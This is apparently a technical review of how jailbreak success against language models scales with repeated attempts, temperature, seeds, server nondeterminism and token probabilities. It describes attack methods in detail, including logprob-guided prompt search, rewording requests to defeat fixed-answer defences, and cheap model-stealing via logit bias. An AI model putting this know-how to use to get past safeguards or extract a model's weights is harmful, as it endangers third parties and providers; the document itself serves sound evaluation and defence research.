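SABER's predictions depend on the shape of the distribution at very small values of p, where 100 attempts reveal little. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applies the method to a combined attack and reports that a single beta distribution fits badly. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, and many others failed on all 100. The study therefore adds a separate group of requests for which p is zero.

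The predicted curve levels off below 100% if such requests really have a p of zero, but keeps rising if their p is only very small. A hundred failures are not enough to tell which is true. A request with a p of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and even one with a p of 3% has about a 5% chance.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. Biroli tested five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and argues that the distribution of p is closer to log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. Extremely small values of p are then rarer than under any beta distribution, so the exponent rises with the number of attempts, and an attacker with a large budget does better than a power law would predict. In Biroli's data, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

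Biroli then compared the two approaches on two Qwen models. Each approach used data from up to 100 variations of each prompt to predict the share of requests that would survive as many as 10,000. Biroli's model was off by a factor of about 1.2, and the beta distribution was off by a factor of 1.7 on one Qwen model and 1.9 on the other.

These results may not apply directly to commercial models. Most of the experiments varied the prompts by adding noise to the numbers that represent them inside the model, which an API doesn't allow. However, a smaller test with garbled text showed the same pattern. The main automatic judge was also very lax. In a blind check on one of the Qwen models, human readers agreed with only 14% of its flags, but with 79% of a stricter judge's. The predictions also held under the stricter judge, so the shape of the curve seems more reliable than its height.

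Biroli also points out that the growth curve can mislead in any test with a limited number of requests. Once the attacker has broken nearly all of them, the results depend on the hardest request, whose chance of surviving falls exponentially with the number of attempts, so the curve appears to speed up. In Biroli's data, this speed-up came from the size of the test set and moved to higher numbers of attempts as the set grew. Earlier researchers had reported it as a change in the law of growth. Once an attack has broken every request in a test set, the results give no information about harder requests outside it.

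In Biroli's model, getting several answers to the same varied prompt, as the n-completions setting allows, helps an attacker nearly as much as trying the same number of new variations, as long as the number of answers stays small. The returns begin to diminish at around six answers per variation for one of the two Qwen models and around eight for the other.

### Why a single attempt can rank models wrongly

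A score from one attempt per request measures only the average p and leaves out the spread. Consider two invented models:

| Model | How p is distributed | ASR@1 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for one request in fifty, practically zero for the rest | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| B | 0.1% for every request | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |

Model B looks ten times safer than model A on a single attempt, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts can break 63% of the requests on B and only 2% on A. Model A has a few serious weaknesses, which its developer could find and fix, while B has a small weakness on every request.

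Such a reversal can happen only if each model is safer on some of the requests. A model with a lower p on every request would be safer at any number of attempts. In Biroli's model, if two language models have the same average resistance, the one whose requests vary more in difficulty is weaker against a few attempts and stronger against many, because its easy requests succeed almost immediately and its hardest ones still fail after many attempts.

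Rankings do change with the number of attempts in real data, though the clearest example compares two attacks rather than two models. Feng and colleagues tested garbled text and ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts, as attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. ADV-LLM did better with one attempt, but garbled text had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, garbled text had succeeded on 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

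The Best-of-N results show a much smaller reversal between models. The attack succeeded slightly more often on Claude 3 Opus than on GPT-4o mini at 250 attempts (75.2% against 74.6%) and slightly less often at 500 (80.1% against 80.6%). These differences are too small to be strong evidence of a real reversal. The figures for Claude 3 Opus at high attempt counts may also be too low, because the attack stopped at some apparent successes that later failed the human check.

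With 159 requests and one attempt at each, a model like B would, by chance, show no successes 85% of the time. A tester then could not tell it from a model whose p is a hundred times lower.

### What system cards report

AI developers publish a system card, a report on safety tests and capabilities, with many of their new models. These reports cover two kinds of attack that are easy to confuse. In the first, the user asks for something harmful. In the second, called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for an innocent user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview treats them in separate sections. It calls some of its harmful-request tests "single-turn", which refers to the length of the conversation, not the number of attempts.

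The results by number of attempts for Mythos Preview are for prompt injection. Gray Swan, an AI security company, produced them with the UK AI Security Institute, using a benchmark of 19 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the card, reports that Mythos Preview had the lowest attack success rate of the models compared at every number of attempts, and that the rate was still near zero at 100. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 also appears to put prompt injection under agentic safety and harmful requests under safeguards, judging by the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

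A low rate of prompt injection at 100 attempts is good evidence that repetition doesn't easily defeat that particular defence. It can't be used as an ASR@100 for harmful requests, because the model has to ignore a stranger's instructions in the first case and refuse the user in the second. Someone who plants text in a web page also normally has no control over the temperature, the number of completions or any other API setting, because the agent's developer chooses them. A user who sends harmful requests through the API can choose every setting the provider leaves open.

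## Whether temperature and random seeds change the odds

Temperature changes the balance between any two tokens according to a simple rule. Since the temperature T divides every score z, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is

P_T(i) / P_T(j) = exp((z_i − z_j) / T) = (P_1(i) / P_1(j))^(1/T),

where P_1 is the probability at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares the ratio, and doubling it takes the square root. A low temperature favours whichever token is already ahead, and a high one helps the token that is behind.

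So whether a high temperature helps an attacker depends on how the model usually responds to the request. The table shows the rule applied to two invented requests, where the first token can only be a refusal or an agreement. At a temperature of 1, the model agrees to the hard request 0.2% of the time and to the easy one 80% of the time.

| Temperature | Hard request, one draw | Hard request, at least once in 100 draws | Easy request, one draw |
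|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.0004% | 0.04% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 0.014% | 1.4% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 18% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 1.6% | 79% | 72% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 99% | 67% |

Suppose a test set contains just these two requests, and every answer that opens with agreement is harmful. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 would lower the expected ASR@1 from 50% to 35% but raise ASR@100 from 50% to 99%.

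### The best of 392 answers

Huang, Gupta and colleagues made the best-known case that these settings matter in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023). They sent harmful requests to open-weight models under 49 combinations of temperature, top-p and top-k and drew eight answers under each, for a total of 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking answer, and a second model judged it. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the attack succeeded on 89% of the requests, while GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, succeeded on 31%.

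In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) object that the two figures measure different things. The GCG figure came from a single answer per request, drawn after 500 steps of search. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts, even if every attempt uses the same settings. Much of the gap between 31% and 89% could therefore come from the number of attempts.

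To separate the two effects, they repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat with the same 100 requests. They drew 49 answers to each request under each of the 49 combinations, and also tested temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, since the original study stopped at 1.0. On the 13B model, a single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time under every combination except those with the highest temperatures, but ASR@49 rose as the temperature increased and as top-p and top-k loosened.

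The results for individual requests followed the same pattern as the invented example. A higher temperature lowered p for many requests and raised it from practically zero to a small positive value for others. The average p barely changed, but fewer requests had no realistic chance of success.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the settings themselves do not raise success, and that the gain comes from combining high randomness with many attempts. This corrects the 2023 claim that some settings make a model more vulnerable on a single try, but it comes close to confirming that temperature matters for someone who plans to make many attempts. The flat average for single attempts may not hold for every model, since single-attempt success on the 7B model rose more clearly with temperature.

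They also drew 50 answers to each of 160 unaltered requests from the 7B model at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for the best method on that model and less than 60% for many of the others, though with a different judge. Many of the 160 requests were mild. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. The 83% is a useful baseline for judging other attacks, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles dangerous requests.

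### One prompt at different temperatures

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, give cleaner numbers for an attacker who keeps sending one prompt. They sent 100 unaltered HarmBench requests to four small open-weight models, repeating each request up to 1,000 times. Two of the models had extra protection: a Llama 3 with circuit breakers, and a Llama 2 trained to refuse even after starting to agree.

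| Model | ASR@1, T = 0 | ASR@1, T = 1 | ASR@100, T = 0.7 | ASR@100, T = 1 | ASR@1,000, T = 0.7 | ASR@1,000, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 8% | 7% | 32% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 12% | 44% | 56% | 61% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 1% | 1% | 4% | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B, extra refusal training | 0% | 1% | 4% | 5% | 9% | 9% |

With a single attempt, greedy decoding gave the attacker slightly better odds on Llama 3.1 8B, but the difference was only four requests. Across all their experiments, Beyer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between greedy answers (16.4% harmful) and single sampled answers (14.1%). They report greedy results for one attempt only, because repeating a prompt under greedy decoding should return the same answer.

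With 1,000 attempts, a temperature of 1 beat 0.7 on three of the four models and tied on the other. On Llama 3.1 8B, 100 attempts at a temperature of 1 broke 56% of the requests. Interpolating between the results for 100 and 1,000 attempts suggests that matching this rate at 0.7 would take about 500 attempts. On Gemma 3 1B, the same method suggests that about 170 attempts at 0.7 would match 100 at a temperature of 1. At these success rates, capping the temperature at 0.7 would multiply an attacker's bill by roughly two to five.

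Beyer and colleagues found that ASR@1,000 on Llama 3.1 8B peaked near a temperature of 1 and then dropped sharply as the answers became incoherent. This is hard to reconcile with the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues measured at a temperature of 2.0. The two teams used different models and requests, and their judges may also explain part of the difference. Chouldechova and colleagues reused classifiers from the 2023 study, and Huang and colleagues had already found that their judge counted some empty or meaningless outputs as harmful. Beyer and colleagues used StrongREJECT, a judge designed to produce few false alarms, but when people checked a sample of the answers it had flagged during other attacks, they confirmed only 54% to 59%. Any gain above a temperature of 1 is doubtful until someone checks the answers by hand.

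An attacker may also be able to manage without changing the temperature. Beyer and colleagues searched for additions to a prompt that made the model's first token as unpredictable as possible but left the later tokens alone, which gives the useful effect of a high temperature without the incoherence. After 50 attempts at each altered prompt, they had got Llama 3.1 8B to comply with 84% of the requests, compared with 46% for the unaltered prompts. Their search used the model's parameters, but they note that the scores for a single token would be enough, and some APIs return these as logprobs.

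The top-p and top-k cut-offs need a different kind of test because they make some answers impossible. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) describes a program that searches through the answers a setting permits instead of drawing them at random. On Llama 3.1 8B, it found harmful answers more than 90% of the time with top-k at 5, 10 or 20, and notably less often with top-p at 0.8 or 0.9. A low top-p can remove every alternative to refusal, while a top-k of 5 always leaves four alternatives. But an agreement token with a probability of 0.2% stays at about 0.2% after the cut, so an attacker who draws answers at random finds it no sooner than without a cut-off.

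### When the attacker also changes the prompt

Temperature matters much less once the prompt varies between attempts. Monteuuis and colleagues tested garbled text, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo (an attack that builds up to its request over several turns) on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Raising the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed the measured success rate by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. They saw a hint of a trend only on the 70B model, where success rose mildly when they raised its temperature during the search for working prompts. Changing the judge's temperature shifted the measured success rate by up to 54 points.

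Some of these tests used only ten requests, so a single request could change the result by ten points, and much of the 18-point range may be noise. The lack of a trend still makes sense, because all four attacks vary the prompts and so don't need the model's sampling to add variety. Hughes and colleagues had similarly found that garbled text still worked at a temperature of 0.

*Jailbroken* (2023) compared greedy decoding with a temperature of 1 for the three strongest attacks on GPT-4. Success rates were similar at both settings, and the attacks ranked in the same order. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) varied temperature while giving the model different personas. Higher temperatures narrowed the differences between personas under one attack and widened them under another, but success rates were only 0 to 18%, too low for firm conclusions.

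A cap on temperature would therefore raise an attacker's costs only while they kept resending the same prompt, and a short program can garble the prompt at no extra charge. Removing the setting, as some providers have done, may achieve even less, because the model then runs at the provider's chosen temperature. If that is close to 1, a resampling attacker already has the best temperature that Beyer and colleagues found.

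### Safety checks that share the caller's temperature

Temperature can also affect a defence built around the model. *Depth, Not Breadth* compares two ways of asking a language model whether a request is harmful. In SAGE, the target model assesses the request and answers it in one piece of text, so the caller's temperature applies to both. In SelfDefend, a separate model makes the assessment at a fixed temperature of 0. For each of 100 requests, the researchers sent one fixed jailbreak prompt 100 times, and they varied only the target's temperature. The table gives the number of requests broken at least once, first at a temperature of 1 and then at 0.

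| Target model | No defence | SAGE (check and answer together) | SelfDefend (separate check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

Removing the randomness eliminated most of SAGE's leaks on the three smaller models. At a temperature of 1, each attempt samples a new safety verdict as well as a new answer, and the attacker needs only one favourable verdict. On the 70B model, the difference between the two defences was within the margin of error.

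The researchers recommend running the safety check as a separate step with no randomness, though they didn't measure how much this would slow the service or how many harmless requests it would block. A provider that did this could still let callers set the temperature without allowing them to resample the check.

### What a seed changes

A seed doesn't alter p. It only determines which of the possible answers the model draws, so resending a request with a new seed is another attempt. Studies that vary the seed are therefore studies of repeated sampling with few attempts.

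In the largest study, *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose label changed between seeds at the same temperature.

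| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Over all 20 answers, the label changed for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. Many of these changes were between a refusal and a hedged partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests whose label changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4% across the models.

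More changes did not mean more harm on average. The rate of full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the answers at that temperature may have been less coherent. Easy requests also lose some of their advantage as the temperature rises, which would lower the rate too.

Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. The unstable requests were mostly ones where the harm is debatable. For example, 89% of the requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

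Larsen also estimated how quickly an attacker could exploit this. Among the cases in which a model fully complied at least once, the median expected number of attempts was two. These cases make up only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, and some involve requests that the model answers most of the time. The method leaves out every request that failed 20 times, so it can't produce an expected number above 20 and gives no estimate for the hard requests on which an attacker would spend most of the money.

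### Why temperature 0 does not always repeat itself

Larsen's table shows changes even at a temperature of 0, where greedy decoding makes no random draws. Some of these changes are mistakes by the judge, which gave different labels to identical answers for 9 of 154 Qwen 2.5 requests and 1 of 643 Llama requests. The answers themselves also often differed. All five greedy answers were identical for 73% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and only 18% of requests to Qwen 2.5 7B.

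The cause is again batching, which shifts the token scores slightly through rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Chips that run language models keep more digits, but they add long lists of numbers to produce each score, and the order of addition can depend on how many requests they are processing together, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains.

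Hydari and Iqbal stress that rounding alone doesn't fully explain why outputs vary, because the same batch can give the same result every time. They cite Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who attribute the variation to servers whose results depend on the batch. A customer can't control which other requests arrive at the same moment. A seed doesn't solve this problem because it fixes only the random draws.

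How often the text changes varies widely:

- In a study of jailbreak defences, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), 6.3% of greedy answers differed when the researchers ran exactly the same prompts again. Typically, the two versions matched for about 450 characters and then went separate ways.
- Monteuuis and colleagues sent harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at a temperature of 0. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.
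- *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports thousands of completions from OpenAI's API with fixed seeds. Differences were rare and concentrated at a few positions in the text.

Outputs can also vary without shared servers. Chouldechova and colleagues occasionally got different answers on their own machines with top-k set to 1, which should always pick the most likely token. They suspected that the causes were splitting the model across several chips and using a low-precision number format.

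*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) found that this noise can turn refusals into harmful answers, but rarely. On three very small models, changing the batch altered the automatic safety label in 0.51% of cases. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. A larger test on 15 models found 81 changes from refusal to compliance and 159 in the other direction.

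*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Server noise is therefore unlikely to make a model answer a request it refuses 99.8% of the time, though it might for a borderline request.

Providers could remove most of this variation. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases with software designed to give the same result regardless of the batch, none changed label, whereas 22 did with the standard version. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service built for repeatable output, reports that 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip matched exactly. A different type of chip gave slightly different scores. Model updates can also change answers, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI has offered a "system fingerprint"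 alongside the seed so developers can track these changes.

### Giving each request one fixed answer

A provider could defend against repeated sampling by giving the same answer every time it receives an identical request. It could use greedy decoding, calculate the seed from the text of the request, or store the answer and reuse it. Someone who sent one request 1,000 times would then get only one real attempt. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, their overall chance would fall from 63% to 0.1%.

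If a provider always returns the same answer to the same request, an attacker can get around this by changing the request. The size of the change needed depends on the provider's method. If the seed is computed from the text, adding a space produces a new seed and a fresh draw with nearly the same p. The same change works on stored answers if the model originally drew them at random. Greedy decoding is harder to defeat, because an added space will rarely make agreement the most likely response when its probability is only 0.2%. The attacker needs a change that shifts the probabilities much more, and the results at a temperature of 0 show that garbling the request can do this.

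The provider could try to recognise variants by standardising the text of each request before choosing the seed or looking up a stored answer. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports a test of this method as part of a different defence. The software standardised the characters, ignored capitals and collapsed extra spaces, but 100 garbled versions of each request were still all different afterwards. Catching reworded requests would require software that compares their meaning.

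Fixed answers would also make a successful attack easier to share. With random draws, a prompt that worked once by luck will probably fail for the next person. If the answer is fixed, the prompt works for everyone until the provider blocks it or changes the model. Calculating the seed from the account as well as the text would prevent this, but each new account would then give an attacker another random draw.

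No published study appears to have tested fixed seeds or fixed answers as a defence against jailbreaking. The closest evidence is the "no defence" column in the table above, where jailbreaks still succeeded on 74 to 86 of the 100 requests under greedy decoding, though server noise could still vary the answers. The jailbreak prompts also succeeded on roughly half of all individual attempts at a temperature of 1, so the attack hardly depended on luck. A fixed answer should do more against plain requests with a small p, since Hughes and colleagues mostly gained little by resending unaltered requests at a temperature of 0.

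## How much token probabilities save an attacker

Logprobs help an adaptive attacker by showing which of two refused prompts came closer to getting the model to comply, so the attacker can keep working on that one. An attacker who only resamples the same prompt doesn't use them.

As a simple example of the saving, suppose that a model opens its answer with agreement one time in a million, and that an attacker makes small random changes to the prompt. One change in ten doubles the odds of agreement, and the rest leave the odds unchanged or lower them. Logprobs let the attacker check each change in one request and keep those that help, so each doubling takes ten requests on average. After about 200 requests and 20 doublings, the model opens with agreement 51% of the time.

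Without logprobs, the attacker would need about 12 million attempts on each prompt to detect even the first doubling of the probability of agreement at two standard errors. Resending the original prompt would take fewer attempts, because it would produce agreement after a million on average.

Real searches don't improve so steadily, and logprobs help only if the API returns one for the token the attacker wants. A list of the 20 most likely tokens omits the 21st, so an attacker may first need a prompt that makes agreement likely enough to appear in the list. The text of a refusal can also be useful, and PAIR uses it to refine the next prompt.

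### A search guided by logprobs

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, showed that this kind of search worked on the leading models of the time. They wrote a template for harmful requests, sometimes adapting it to the target model, and added a string to the end. A program changed the string at random and kept the changes that raised the logprob of an agreeable first word. For a difficult request, the program could start from a string that had already worked on an easier one, a method they call self-transfer. GPT-4 judged the answers, so an agreeable opening was not enough to count as a success.

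| Model | ASR, template alone | ASR, template with search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |

The attacks also reached 100% on GPT-3.5 and a range of open-weight models, including one trained to resist GCG. All these models are now old.

The 20 log probabilities that OpenAI's API returned for each token position were enough to guide the search. But the values varied slightly between identical requests, which made the search less effective because a random fluctuation could look like an improvement.

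The table doesn't show how many attempts the logprobs saved. The search used many more requests than the template alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts, as in the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. A fairer test would have given a search without logprobs the same number of attempts. High success rates are possible without logprobs, as Hughes and colleagues reached 89% on GPT-4o with garbled text alone, although they used different requests and up to 10,000 attempts per request.

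Hiding logprobs doesn't fully protect a model from this method either. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that some of the strings they had developed on other models also worked on some Claude models, whose API didn't return logprobs. An attacker can therefore run the search on a model that provides logprobs, such as an open-weight model, and send only the finished prompt to the target.

### Attempts needed at four levels of disclosure

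Kaneko and Baldwin came closer to measuring how much token probabilities save an attacker. They attacked seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They tested jailbreaks, attacks that extract a system prompt (a developer's hidden instructions to the model), and attacks that recover text a model has been trained to forget. They allowed each attack up to 2,000 attempts.

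The researchers varied what the attacker could see. At the lowest level, this was only the text of the answer. The other levels added token probabilities, the model's visible reasoning, or both. (They call the probabilities "logits", a term that usually means the raw scores before softmax.)

The two adaptive attacks were GCG and PAIR. This version of GCG changed one token of an added string at a time and compared the probabilities of agreeable and refusing words in the model's answer. When the probabilities weren't available, it estimated them by sampling answers. PAIR gave the attacking model the average score of the answer as extra feedback. The non-adaptive attack rephrased the request until it succeeded or reached the limit.

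| What the adaptive attacker could see | Approximate number of attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Text of the answer | 1,000 |
| Text and token probabilities | 100 |
| Text and full visible reasoning | A few dozen |

If the price per attempt is constant, token probabilities would cut the attacker's bill by a factor of about ten. This figure is rough, and the paper is inconsistent about the savings. Its results section reports that revealing both probabilities and reasoning cuts the number of attempts about tenfold, but its conclusion gives a factor of ten to a hundred. The conclusion also describes a drop from "thousands" of queries to tens, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 2,000.

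The non-adaptive attack gained nothing from token probabilities because it didn't use them. Other simple attacks might still benefit.

Visible reasoning may have helped more than probabilities because it can reveal which part of a request led to the refusal. But for GPT-4o mini and the OLMo models, the researchers got this reasoning by prompting the models to think step by step. That can change the answer as well as what the attacker sees, so some of the saving may come from a higher p.

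Another weakness is that a jailbreak counted as successful whenever OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier, flagged the answer as harmful in any category. It can flag a refusal that discusses the request in detail, or miss dangerous instructions written in neutral language. The jailbreak figures are therefore the number of attempts needed to produce flagged text, and a useful harmful answer may take fewer or more. The tenfold ratio may be more reliable than the counts, because the same classifier was used at every level.

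#### Temperature and top-p

Kaneko and Baldwin also lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 and, separately, top-p from 0.95 to 0.5. On average across the seven models, the less varied answers gave the attacker less information, and the attacks needed more attempts. In their measurements, the number of attempts was inversely proportional to the information, so halving the information doubled the attempts, although they call this an "exponential rise in attack effort". At any given temperature or top-p, revealing token probabilities or reasoning still reduced the number of attempts substantially.

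This appears to conflict with the tests by Monteuuis and colleagues, in which temperature had no consistent effect on adaptive attacks. The way GCG worked here may explain some of the difference, because an attacker who estimates probabilities by sampling learns much less at a low temperature, when even thousands of samples may contain only refusals. An attack that uses the wording of refusals doesn't depend on seeing the model agree.

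### A lower bound that is too high

Kaneko and Baldwin also claim to have proved a minimum number of attempts that applies to any attacker:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I.

ε is the chance of error the attacker will accept, and I is the mutual information, the average amount one answer reveals about what the paper calls the target (the fact the attacker wants to know). Mutual information is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

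The formula fails in the simplest case. Suppose the target is the answer to such a question and a single reply reveals it completely, so I is 1. The attacker then knows the answer with certainty after one attempt, but the formula gives a minimum of seven attempts for an error of 1% and 20 for an error of one in a million.

The mistake comes after a correct step. The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how accurately anyone can guess a hidden fact from a given amount of information. For a question with two equally likely answers, it gives

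N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I,

where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). The function h measures how much uncertainty remains when the guess is wrong with probability ε. It approaches zero as ε gets smaller, so the minimum approaches 1/I and stops growing. The paper instead puts an upper limit of log₂(1/ε) on the remaining uncertainty and then treats that limit as the amount of information the attacker must collect, which doesn't follow.

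The table compares the two formulas, with the results rounded up to whole attempts.

| Accepted error (ε) | Paper's formula, I = 1 | Fano's inequality, I = 1 | Paper's formula, I = 0.1 | Fano's inequality, I = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 34 | 6 |
| 1% | 7 | 1 | 67 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| One in a million | 20 | 1 | 200 | 10 |

Fano's inequality gives only a minimum, so an attacker may need more attempts. But the paper's formula can also be too high when each answer reveals only part of the information. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of revealing the target completely and otherwise reveals nothing, so I is 0.1. After 38 attempts, the chance of having learned nothing is below 2%, and if the attacker guesses at random in that case, the overall chance of error is below 1%. The formula gives a minimum of 67 attempts for the same error rate.

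The bound does hold when the target is one of a very large number of possible texts, such as a long system prompt, but it is then far too low to be of much use. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely texts, a version of Fano's inequality for many possibilities gives a minimum of 98/I attempts for an error of 1%, while the paper's formula gives only 6.6/I. Most of the attempts are needed to collect the 100 bits of the secret, and the accepted error has little effect on the total.

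The version that Kaneko and Baldwin published at NeurIPS 2025 contains the same theorem and proof. This matters because they propose using the formula to choose rate limits. In the example with a 10% chance of revelation, a provider might allow 60 attempts, believing that an attacker needed 67, when 38 would be enough.

The flaw doesn't affect the measured number of attempts, because the researchers counted those directly. In adaptive attacks, attempts fell in almost exact inverse proportion to the estimated information. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the slopes for these attacks ranged from −0.97 to −1.03, depending on the model, compared with −0.32 to 0.26 for non-adaptive attacks. A slope of −1 fits Fano's inequality as well as it fits the paper's formula, since both divide by I.

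The estimates of information are harder to interpret. For a jailbreak, the target is whether the classifier judges the answer harmful, which depends only on the text. Anyone with the text and the classifier can work out the result, so token probabilities cannot add information about it. Yet the paper reports that revealing reasoning or probabilities adds about half a bit per attempt. The researchers estimated the information by training a small language model to relate what the attacker sees to the result, so the extra half bit may partly reflect that the additional signals made the result easier for that model to predict. The bound also concerns learning a hidden fact, whereas a jailbreaker needs the model to produce an answer, and knowing that one prompt will fail does not supply another that works.

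### Stealing part of a model

The best-known restrictions on logprobs came from research into model stealing. Model stealing mainly harms the company whose secrets leak, whereas a jailbreak that produces a harmful answer can endanger other people. Both attacks can use the same API settings, but a jailbreaker can work with the probability of one token that signals agreement. The model-stealing attack developed by Carlini and colleagues needs the scores of thousands of tokens, for thousands of different prompts.

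The attack relies on how a language model's last layer turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every token. In a model with two internal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens, each prompt produces a list of five scores, but every list is a mixture of the same two patterns. Once an attacker has two lists that aren't multiples of each other, every further list is a combination of those two. An attacker can therefore find the number of internal numbers, known as the model's width, by counting how many lists it takes before new ones add nothing.

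The same method works on a full-size model. It estimated the width of Pythia 1.4B, an open-weight model, as 2,047, and the true width is 2,048. An attacker can also use the lists to recover the last layer itself, except for an unknown linear transformation. The lists do not reveal earlier layers, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them.

OpenAI's API returned only the five highest logprobs, but logit bias made it possible to obtain the rest. An attacker could boost four chosen tokens into the top five and compare them with the token that normally came first. Subtracting the known bias gave their original scores relative to that token. Repeating this for a vocabulary of 100,000 took 25,000 requests for each complete list. Each request was very short, so the total cost was still low:

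| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had permitted the tests. It confirmed that the widths were correct but asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish them. To keep the weights secure, the researchers didn't extract the last layer of either GPT-3.5 model.

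Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 lists of token probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo in February 2024 and published an estimate that its width was at most about 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the real width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two or sums of them, and that errors in the data had raised the estimate. They inferred that the model had about 7 billion parameters if its design was conventional.

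The API also gave them different results for the same request, so they treated it as several slightly different copies of the model, any of which might answer. Logit bias on other tokens doesn't change the gap between the logprobs of the top two tokens, so they used that gap to identify which copy had answered and kept each copy's results separate.

#### What logprobs saved

An attacker can also steal a model without logprobs if the API accepts logit bias. The attacker increases the bias on a token until the model outputs it. The bias needed shows how far the token's score was below the top token's. Finding that bias takes several requests, whereas a logprob gives the score directly.

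Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096:

| Method | Requests for each complete list | Cost of all the lists needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias without logprobs | 800,000 | $16,384 |
| With logprobs, ideal conditions | 20,000 | $410 |
| With logprobs, allowing for rounding errors | 25,000 | $512 |
| With logprobs, allowing for varying servers | 133,000 | $2,724 |

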